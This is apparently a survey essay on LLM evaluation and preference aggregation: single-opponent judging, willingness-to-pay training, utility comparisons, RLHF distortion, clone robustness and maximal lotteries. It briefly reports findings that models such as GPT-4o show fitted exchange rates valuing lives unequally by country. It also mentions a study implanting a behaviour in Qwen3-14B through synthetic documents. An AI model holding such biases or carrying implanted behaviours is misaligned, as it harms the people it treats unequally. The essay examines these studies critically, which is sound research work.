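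Comparing every pair of models takes many comparisons, so benchmarks often compare each model with a single opponent instead. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 opponents on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation between the single-opponent ranking and the all-pairs ranking ranged from 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B, a middling opponent, to 0.82 with o3, the strongest. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave little information about which of the other models was better.

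Such prompts also make a benchmark effectively smaller. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the opponent differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 617 prompts with differing results to detect this reliably. With o3 as the opponent, this means 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. They recommend an opponent of middling ability, which makes the comparison more precise. But replacing a strong opponent with a middling one can change which of two uneven models should win, as it does for A and B.

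### What a win leaves out

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that pairwise choices leave out how much an improvement matters. In their main example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B improves the spelling and style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, A is far better overall.

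No method that uses only ordinal comparisons of responses can always find the most preferred model. Suppose only two models are available and they differ on two prompts. The first model has the better response to prompt 1, and the second has the better response to prompt 2. Now imagine two developers who agree about which response is better on each prompt. One prefers the first model because they think prompt 1 matters more, and the other prefers the second because they think prompt 2 matters more. Their comparisons produce exactly the same dataset, however many are collected, so any method has to choose the same model for both developers and will be wrong for one of them.

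The theorem is about a single developer's preferences, so the problem arises even when people don't disagree. Whitfill and Slocum assume that these preferences over models satisfy conditions like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The developer then ranks models by the average of some reward r(x, y). Apart from a constant on each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking, this reward is unique up to one positive factor shared by all prompts. But ordinal comparisons would still fit if we multiplied the rewards on each prompt by a different positive factor, and those factors determine how to weigh one prompt against another.

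The weakness comes partly from comparing responses one prompt at a time. If a developer instead chose between A's answers to all three prompts and B's answers to all three, that single ordinal choice would show which model the developer prefers. Comparing full sets of answers isn't practical when models differ on thousands of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone might take weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

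Noisy choices could help in principle, because the Bradley-Terry model infers the sizes of the gaps from choice frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so the model assigns them similar gaps. Their objection is convincing because frequency reflects how reliably people notice and agree on a difference, and a trivial difference can be easy to notice.

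### Asking graders what an improvement is worth

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked graders for their willingness to pay, the most they would give to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five graders, using prompts and responses from Chatbot Arena and from an Anthropic dataset. Graders reported that giving an amount as well as a choice made each judgment take 6% to 10% longer. Willingness to pay was high in one case where the worse response to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message, and low in another where both responses correctly explained what a nuclear family is.

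Training then fits the difference between two rewards to the stated payment w, by minimizing

(r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w)².

If there is enough data and payments measure value correctly, maximizing the resulting average reward always selects the most preferred available model. The researchers used a version that trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that also trains the model directly but uses ordinary choices.

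On judgments held out from training, the error in predicting payments was 56% lower after training on payments than after training on choices. So the payments contain a predictable pattern that ordinary choices don't capture. But we would expect training on payments to help predict payments, and the pattern need not be importance. Payments would also be predictable if graders simply paid more for longer responses.

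Whitfill and Slocum also point out that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution, and count this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That seems mistaken, because the logistic curve in the model describes how often graders would choose each response if they judged the same pair repeatedly. It doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that graders could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the payment-based method favoured a model the grader liked at least as much as the other 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the choice-based method. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is good evidence that payments help to resolve tradeoffs between prompts, but it is weakened because the researchers piloted several designs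 and expanded this one after seeing promising results. Counting choices was also usually good enough in these small cases.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset with each method.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
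| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

We would expect this pattern if training on payments shifted effort from style to substance. But the unweighted figures are barely above chance, and the paper gives no margins of error for any of these results. The benefit also depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the original model. The advantage in the payment-weighted measure was 4 percentage points at the main setting, 5 with a stronger penalty and 28 with a weaker one. The Arena-Hard result is itself a win rate, so it can't show that the model improved on the prompts that matter most.

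### Is money an even scale?

Whitfill and Slocum chose money over ratings because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. For dollar amounts to give the right tradeoffs, an extra dollar must have the same value at every amount. Payments from different graders also need a common unit.

A dollar is generally worth less to richer people. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) uses happiness surveys from more than 50 countries to estimate that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to income to the power −1.26. Doubling someone's income would then cut the value of a dollar to 42% of what it was, so a grader with twice the income would offer about 2.4 times as much for an equally valuable improvement. The estimate also depends on how people use the happiness scales in those surveys.

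Whitfill and Slocum divide each grader's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, which removes any constant factor of this kind. This also assumes that the true values vary equally for every grader, which raises the problem of comparing different people's utilities. For a single grader, gaining or losing a few dollars hardly changes the value of the next dollar. That is less safe to assume for large amounts, such as what someone would pay to avoid potentially fatal advice.

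The graders also never had to pay. If people overstated every amount by the same factor, the ranking of models wouldn't change. Whitfill and Slocum defend hypothetical payments by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, in which Murphy, Allen and colleagues compared stated with actual payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was only 1.35, but the mean was 2.60, and the overstatement grew with the amount. In their simplest model, a stated $7.18 corresponds to an actual payment of $3.89, and a stated $26.55 to $10.24. A 3.7-fold difference in stated amounts therefore corresponds to only a 2.6-fold difference in actual payments.

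Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found a smaller average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies, and the overstatement was larger for more valuable products. Direct questions, which Whitfill and Slocum used, gave more accurate answers than methods that infer payments from choices among products. So stretching at the top of the scale may be mild, but it could still exaggerate the importance of serious errors relative to small ones.

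Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that the amounts people say they would pay for public causes show how strongly they feel about an issue, not how much they would trade for it. In one study, different groups of people judged 37 issues, such as protecting a threatened falcon. The ranking of the issues by average stated payment had a correlation of 0.76 with their ranking by importance on a scale from 0 to 6. Stated payments also respond too little to the size of a problem, because people react to a typical example and neglect how many cases there are.

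Kahneman and colleagues add that people judge the intensity of a feeling relative to other things of the same kind. A grader might compare a medical error with other medical errors and a clumsy sentence with other clumsy sentences, and offer similar amounts to fix a typical example of each. This could be a serious problem, because payments are supposed to settle the tradeoff between such flaws. Kahneman and colleagues' evidence comes from public issues, and people may be better at valuing responses they could use themselves. But Whitfill and Slocum's data don't rule out this problem, so the stated amounts may be closer to ratings than to prices.

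### What the two theorems imply together

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem and Whitfill and Slocum's are both correct, although the first seems to rule out weighting prompts by importance and the second seems to require it. They are compatible because the uniqueness of win rate depends on using the same h for every prompt. Suppose an evaluator counts each medical prompt 100 times as much as any other. The resulting score still treats mixtures in proportion and still rises whenever p does. The only reason it isn't an h-win rate is that a probability of 0.7 adds more on a medical prompt than on another one. Using one h everywhere assumes that equal preference probabilities are equally important, and the impossibility theorem shows that comparisons within prompts can't test this assumption.

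No choice of h can make up for the missing information. If graders prefer model A to the opponent with probability 0.99 on a medical prompt and 0.5 on a request to polish a letter, and the probabilities for model B are reversed, the two models get the same score under every h. An evaluator can break the tie by including more medical prompts. But that wouldn't distinguish a response that corrects a dangerous dose from one that corrects a typo if both answer medical prompts and graders prefer each correction 99% of the time.

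The weights therefore have to come from somewhere else, such as payments, severity ratings, gambles or choices between whole sets of answers. They often don't need to be precise. If A does at least as well as B on every prompt against every response the opponent gives, and better on some, A comes out ahead under any h and any positive weights. In other cases, the evaluator can calculate what weights would change the verdict. When p was 0.6 and 0.6 for A and 0.95 and 0.2 for B, A loses its lead in win rate if prompt 1 counts more than 1.14 times as much as prompt 2, so a small change in the weights could reverse the verdict. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, A overtakes B once the medical correction counts for more than the two stylistic improvements together. The evaluator only needs to know that the correction is worth more than twice as much as one of them, not whether it is worth 10 or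 500 times as much.

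## Can utilities of different people or models be added or compared?

Averaging rewards or ratings across graders adds up the preferences of different people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's choices between gambles determine their utilities only up to a positive affine transformation, so the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. Choices alone therefore don't show whether one person's unit equals another's.

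Suppose option X gives two people utilities of 4 and 1, and option Y gives them 2 and 1.5.

| | X | Y | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original units | 4, 1 | 2, 1.5 | X wins, 5 to 3.5 | X wins, 4 to 3 |
| Second person's utilities times ten | 4, 10 | 2, 15 | Y wins, 17 to 14 | X wins, 40 to 30 |

Both rows describe the same two people with the same preferences. Multiplying the second person's utilities by ten in the second row changes which outcome has the higher sum, because that person then counts for ten times as much. It doesn't change which outcome has the higher product, because both products are multiplied by ten.

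### What each kind of comparison permits

Economists including Amartya Sen, Kevin Roberts, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers classified rules for combining people's utilities by which comparisons between people each rule requires. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) builds on this work. The table assumes that one option ranks above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two, and that swapping two people's utilities doesn't change the ranking.

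| What we can compare between people | Changes that keep it | Rules permitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, and utilities are ordinal | a separate increasing function for each person | none |
| Levels (who is better off) | the same increasing function for everyone | ranking by the worst-off person, with ties going to the next worst-off |
| Nothing, but utilities are cardinal | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | none without a baseline |
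| Units (who gains more) | auᵢ + bᵢ | the sum |
| Levels and units | auᵢ + b | the sum, the worst-off rule and mixtures of them |

The third row shows that cardinal utilities alone don't help. If we treat people equally, an option that gives (1, 0) ties with one that gives (0, 1). Doubling the first person's unit turns this into a tie between (2, 0) and (0, 1). But then (2, 0) also ties with (1, 0), although the first person prefers it and the second is indifferent.

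If two people's utilities share a unit, the argument for ranking options by their sum is almost as short. For example, the options (4, 1) and (2, 3) have equal sums. Since each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 2 from the first person's utilities and 1 from the second's without changing the ranking. This gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), which tie because they differ only in which person gets the 2.

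### The product of gains

A baseline, such as what each person gets if there is no agreement, fixes everyone's zero. If each person's utility still has its own unit, we can compare that person's gains under two options by their ratio, which doesn't depend on the unit, instead of their difference. This leads to ranking options by the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's gains over the baseline. For example, gains of (4, 1) and (2, 2) both have a product of 4. Halving the first person's gains gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which both have a product of 2, so the options still tie.

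*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) applies it to the price of anarchy, a common measure of inefficiency. This is the best total welfare the players could reach, divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Neither player cooperates in the only equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 6/4, or 1.5.

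Tripling the first player's payoffs doesn't change how anyone plays, but it raises the price to 13/8, because the total is now highest when only the first player defects. With the Nash product, the ratio is 9/4 before and after the tripling. These match the ratios in Shilov and colleagues' example. The size of the ratio is still partly a convention, since the geometric mean ranks outcomes the same way as the product but gives 3/2.

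The product depends on the baseline. In the opening example, suppose the second person would get 0.8 without an agreement. The gains are then (4, 0.2) from X and (2, 0.7) from Y, so Y has the larger product (1.4 versus 0.8). The rule also fails if people can fall below the baseline, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Shilov and colleagues assume that every other outcome is better than the baseline for everyone. For a chatbot, the baseline might be a refusal, and some responses are worse for someone than a refusal.

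A common objection is that the product ignores intensity. Suppose the larger numbers in the second row of the opening table reflect a real difference in stakes, because the choice affects the first person's convenience and the second person's chance of surviving an illness. The product still favours X, since X doubles the first person's gain while Y raises the second's by only 50%. Anyone who thinks we can compare such stakes, even roughly, has good reason to reject this result. Shilov and colleagues accept that their bounds show the true loss from inefficiency only if we know how the players' utilities compare.

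### Normalising by range or variance

An evaluator can also give everyone the same unit by convention. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, which assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally to everyone. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which assumes that everyone's utilities vary equally across the options. Either method cancels the tenfold change of unit.

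If X and Y are the only options, range normalisation scores each person's favourite 1 and the other option 0, so X and Y tie whatever the original utilities were. Adding a third option, Z, breaks the tie, even though Z comes last.

| Utilities from Z | Normalised total for X | Normalised total for Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

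In the first row, Z is so bad for the first person that the difference between X and Y looks small by comparison. In the second row, the same is true for the second person. Variance normalisation picks the same winners here.

Range and variance normalisation give different results when people like different numbers of options. Suppose that, out of 100 options, one person likes a single option and another likes 50, and each is indifferent among the rest. Range normalisation gives both people a utility gap of 1 between the options they like and the others. Variance normalisation gives the first person a gap of about 10 and the second a gap of 2, so the first person has about five times the influence on that one option.

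### A unit from outside

Caradonna and Raines propose measuring everyone's utility against something that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Suppose each person's utility is an amount of money plus some personal function of everything else. An extra dollar then adds 1 to everyone's utility, wherever they start. More generally, they call utilities comparable if some way of changing outcomes, applied in any feasible amount t, adds t to everyone's utility. They prove that summing utilities is then the only rule that meets the conditions above and uses no more than this common unit.

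Such a unit can't exist if there is some outcome from which no change would make everybody better off. This could easily happen when users want opposite things from a model.

There are often several possible units for comparing people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines consider people choosing between lotteries over money prizes, who therefore agree on the best and worst prizes. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, adding the comparable utilities is the same as adding range-normalised ones. If the unit is a proportional increase in the chance of avoiding the worst prize, adding them ranks lotteries by the Nash product, which is the product of everyone's expected gains over the worst prize. This is because doubling that chance, with the relative chances of the other prizes unchanged, doubles each person's expected gain and so adds log 2 to its logarithm.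 The comparable utilities are therefore the logarithms of the gains, and adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the gains.

On this account, range normalisation and the Nash product each compare people in a particular unit, though they may seem to avoid such comparisons. For sufficiently varied preferences over lotteries, the only possible units are shifts of probability, proportional changes and combinations of the two. The theory doesn't determine which to choose, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel.

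### Training on the choices of people who disagree

Standard preference training pools choices from many people and fits a single reward model, as if they all came from one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility this can lose. The distortion of a training method is

(best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve) / (average utility of the trained policy),

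in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of what was possible.

They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The constant β is the same for everyone. They study one prompt at a time with unlimited comparisons, and allow only policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. Their main bounds use the quantity

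D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, if each person makes one comparison | at least D | at least D |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO | more than D, at most D² | can grow exponentially with β |

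RLHF here means fitting one reward model and then training a policy to maximize its score. Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other allowed policy. With β = 5, D is about 2.5 and D² is about 6.4.

We can see where D comes from by taking β = 5 and supposing that 20% of people assign utility 1 to option a and 0 to every other option, while the other 80% assign 0 to a and 0.1 to every other option. Option a then has an average utility of 0.2, and every other option has 0.08. But a wins only 50% of its comparisons, the same as every other option, so the data can't show which option is a. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens out. If each person made several comparisons, a method could in principle detect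 the minority from the pattern of answers. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound D still applies to any method that rarely chooses an option that loses to all the others.

RLHF can do much worse with a KL limit because it may choose between two options based on how each compares with a third. Suppose 97% of people give options a, b and c utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and 3% give them 0, 1 and 0. If nearly all comparisons involve c, RLHF scores b above a, because b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c only 3.2% of the time. If the reference model almost never produces c, the KL limit rules c out and RLHF picks b, even though b's average utility is 0.03 and a's is 0.19. With β = 10, the ratio of a's average utility to b's is more than 600 in a similar population. If the two options in each comparison are not sampled independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for a given β.

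Nash learning avoids this because it tests each policy against the other allowed policies, including the best one. Gölz and colleagues prove that if a policy wins at least half the time against the best allowed policy, it has at least 1/D of the best policy's average utility.

These are worst cases, so they don't estimate how much a real system loses. They also rely on a strong comparison between people, because a shared β means that two people who choose equally consistently between two options have equally large utility gaps. Someone who is merely more decisive therefore counts as caring more. The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. If every option gave everyone an extra 1 unit of utility, nobody's choices would change, but the averages of 0.2 and 0.08 would become 1.2 and 1.08, so their ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.1 while their difference stayed at 0.12.

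Leaderboards that fit one set of Bradley-Terry scores to many users' votes have the same problem. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model on the list, especially if the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers now fit utilities to language models' own choices as well. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. They presented pairs in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next along a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

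P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. An 84% preference could therefore mean a gap of 1 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 2 with a spread of 2, and only comparisons with other outcomes can tell these apart.

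Adding the same constant to every μ doesn't change any probability, and neither does multiplying every μ and σ by the same positive number. So each model's utilities have their own zero and unit, as a person's do.

| Claim | Does it survive rescaling each model separately? |
| --- | --- |
| The model prefers x to y | yes |
| The gap between x and y is twice the gap between y and z | yes |
| Two models' utilities have a correlation of 0.8 | yes |
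| Two models' utilities have a cosine similarity of 0.8 | only if each model's utilities have mean zero |
| Model A values x more than model B does | no |
| x is twice as valuable as y | no |

The claim about gaps also relies on the normal curve. Mazeika and colleagues have some independent evidence for it, because they also asked the models about gambles. The fitted utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes in larger models than in smaller ones.

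Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more similar utilities, based on cosine similarities and on the standard deviation between models' utilities for the same outcome. Cosine similarity can mislead if the zero is arbitrary. For example, the utilities (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) are exact opposites but have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Subtracting 2 from each number changes the similarity to −1. Cosine similarity equals correlation once each model's utilities have mean zero, and Mazeika and colleagues describe their result as a correlation. The standard deviation between models is meaningful only if their utilities also share a unit, since shrinking all the utilities would reduce it without making the models' preferences more similar.

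### Exchange rates between lives

The most striking results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates, such as the finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to outcomes that each specified a number N of some good X, and then fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b,

with separate constants a and b for each good. An exchange rate comes from finding quantities of two goods with equal utility.

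Rescaling the model's utilities doesn't change an exchange rate, because equal utilities stay equal. An exchange rate needs only ordinal information. An evaluator could offer one life in Japan against growing numbers of lives in the United States and see when the model switches. This makes exchange rates safer than claims that one life is "twice as valuable" as another in units of utility. However, the published rates come from the fitted curves rather than from such a direct test.

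If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their constants b. Suppose two models both have a gap of d = 0.23 between equal numbers of lives from two countries. The exchange rate is 1.26 with a slope of 1, but 10 with a slope of 0.1. Both models favour one country equally strongly when the numbers are equal, but the second responds less to the number of lives. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a small national bias combined with insensitivity to numbers.

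If the slopes differ, the exchange rate between two goods changes with quantity. Suppose U(N) is ln N for good X and 0.5 ln N + 1 for good Y. One unit of Y is then worth 2.7 units of X, but 100 units of Y are worth only 27 units of X. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one rate, which hides this change.

They report that the logarithmic curve usually fits very closely, and they leave out goods with a mean squared error above 0.05. But that limit allows a typical error of 0.22 in utility, about the same as the gap that produced a rate of 10 in the example with the flatter curve. Fitting several quantities averages out some of this error, but publishing the slopes and margins of error along with the rates would still be useful.

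The prompt asks which of two states of the world the model would prefer, so the answers don't directly show whose lives it would sacrifice if it had to decide. Mazeika and colleagues found highly correlated utilities when they changed the language, the wording or the labels of the options. But utilities can be highly correlated across hundreds of outcomes even when a few small gaps between them change, and exchange rates can depend heavily on those gaps.

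### Comparing personas and predicting effort

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had one model, Gemma-3-27B, choose between tasks it might complete while playing different personas, and fitted separate utilities for each persona. Because each fit has its own zero and unit, they converted the utilities to z-scores within each persona before comparing averages for topics such as mathematics or harmful requests. Correlations between personas' utilities don't need this conversion, and they ranged from 0.51 between a mathematician and a strategist to −0.27 between a slacker and an evil persona.

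Converting utilities to z-scores is variance normalisation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every persona the same overall strength of preference. Z-scores can therefore show that the evil persona ranks harmful tasks higher relative to its other options than the default assistant does, but not that its preference for them is stronger than the assistant's preference for its own favourites.

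*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) compares models by averaging |2P − 1| over pairs of outcomes, where P is the fitted probability of preferring the first. The average is 0 if the model is indifferent between all the outcomes and 1 if it always makes the same choice on each pair. Qwen3-14B's average fell from 0.65 to 0.33 after training on synthetic documents designed to implant a behaviour. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the probabilities, so the average can be compared across models without a common unit of utility. But it measures how consistently a model chooses, which isn't necessarily how much it cares about the outcomes.

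How hard a model works for an outcome could provide an outside test of how much it cares about that outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate texts. They told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit.

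In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the utilities predicted which outcomes the models chose but not how well they worked for those outcomes, so effort on these tasks can't be used as a common unit for comparing the strength of different models' preferences. The models could have done better work, since telling them to try hard improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations. The promised outcome could also affect quality, because work for a plainly harmful cause was worse than work with no cause attached. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, so fitted utilities predict some answers outside the original format, but those answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, are still stated choices.

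## Does duplicating, splitting or renaming outcomes change the result?

Adding a third option can change which of two others has the higher normalised total, even if the third comes last. This can also happen when the new option is a near-copy of an old one. Suppose five raters rank two responses, A and B, and three prefer A. Borda counting, a voting method, gives a response one point each time a rater ranks it above another response, so A wins by 3 points to 2. If someone then adds B′, a lightly edited copy of B that every rater ranks just below B, then B beats A by 7 points to 6.

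| | Points from each of the three who prefer A | Points from each of the two who prefer B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B′ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The two raters who prefer B rank B′ between B and A, so B's lead over A in each of their rankings grows from one point to two. The other three still put A one point ahead of B.

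Voting theorists call B and B′ clones because no rater ranks any other option between them. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) traces this definition to Nicolaus Tideman, who proposed in 1987 that removing a clone should never change whether one of its group wins, or whether any particular option outside it wins. Borda counting fails this test because clones can help their group win. Ordinary voting, where each person names one favourite, fails because clones can split their group's votes. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, a Democrat won with 116,677 votes while two Republicans split about 60% of the vote.

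### Reward learning as Borda counting

Bradley-Terry reward learning behaves like Borda counting when raters disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for a single prompt with unlimited comparisons, where each response y has its own free score r(y). At the scores that minimize the training loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that

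average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z),

where z is drawn from the responses in the dataset, and a response ties with itself. The right side is y's average win rate, which is its Borda score on another scale. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher score.

In the example, fitting the model to A and B alone puts A ahead by 0.41. With B′ added to the data, the fit puts B ahead by 0.31 and predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

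If all raters shared one reward function and chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, duplicating an outcome would not change the ranking, because the fitted scores could match every preference probability. When raters disagree, there may be no scores that match them all. Training then matches only each outcome's average win rate, which depends on the other outcomes in the dataset, so adding even an exact copy can change the ranking. Suppose raters prefer B to A 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C 75% of the time.

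| Responses in the dataset | A's average win rate | B's average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 55% | 56.7% |
| A, B, C and an exact copy of C | 60% | 57.5% |

A does better than B against C, and the copy makes that advantage count twice.

Some developers replace the judgments on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which would keep the original winner first in both examples. But adding a clone can also change this ranking. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each response wins one contest. Adding a copy of B that ties with B gives A a second win and B only an extra half, so A now ranks first.

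### Making reward learning robust to near-copies

Developers can delete exact copies, but language models can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) therefore defines robustness to approximate clones, using a space where similar responses are close together. A training method is robust if, for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ and gives the two responses rewards within δ of each other. The condition applies only when the data match the population's true preference probabilities, because a new response in a small dataset may add useful information.

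They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training with regularisation is not robust in this sense. Their alternative gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, and weights each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. In one example, the space is a square with responses at three corners, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response next to the third corner changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the new response and its neighbour share the rest. In the table above, if C and its exact copy split C's weight, B is again ahead of A.

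Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust if each rater's rewards change only gradually across the space, which makes raters nearly indifferent between near-copies. The five raters in the opening example aren't nearly indifferent, because all of them prefer B to B′. Weighting doesn't make A win in that example. Even if B and B′ split B's weight equally, B's weighted win rate is 57.5% and A's is 55%.

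Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions of art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With weighting, the averages hardly changed. The experiment used one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice. They expect ordinary answers to this prompt to be less sharply divided by topic.

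Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are nearly identical as text, but a method that treated them as copies would be dangerous.

### Leaderboards and maximal lotteries

The same arithmetic applies to whole models. Suppose A, B and C are three models on a leaderboard that compares every pair equally often, with the same preference probabilities as before. On a chess-style rating scale, B is about 12 points ahead of A. If C's developer enters an identical copy of C, A moves about 19 points ahead of B. Berker and colleagues note that a developer can easily enter a slightly fine-tuned copy of a model on Chatbot Arena.

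It isn't clear how much clones distort real leaderboards. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) found that Elo, the rating system from chess, reliably reduced ranking errors in practice despite its known failures in theory. But in the paper's synthetic data, the rankings on individual tasks varied around a single true ranking. Clones are more of a concern when groups of users have systematically different preferences.

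A maximal lottery avoids the problem by giving each model a probability instead of a score. It sets the probabilities so that a model drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. If a majority prefers one model to each of the others, that model gets all the probability. A majority preferred B to each of the other two models, and adding copies of C doesn't change that. If three models beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a third, and an exact copy of one only shares that model's third.

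*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these lotteries can be very sensitive to who votes. In its example, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users both prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. Each preference holds 80% of the time. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 gets all the probability. If 49% do, the combined preferences form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 get almost 50% each.

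Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximize the worst win rate over a range of possible mixes of users. They prove that adding variants of a model leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged if no variant does better than the original against any opponent. On votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robust lottery that allowed for any mix of prompt languages split its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the groups where it had been lowest and slightly lowered it where it had been highest.

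These methods identify a small set of top models instead of giving a full ranking, so a developer whose model gets zero probability can't tell whether it came close. Ordinary maximal lotteries also ignore the size of a majority when one model beats all the others, so B gets no less probability for doing worse than A against C. Robust lotteries also lose the guarantee that a lottery that is best for each of two ranges of user mixes is still best when the two populations are combined.

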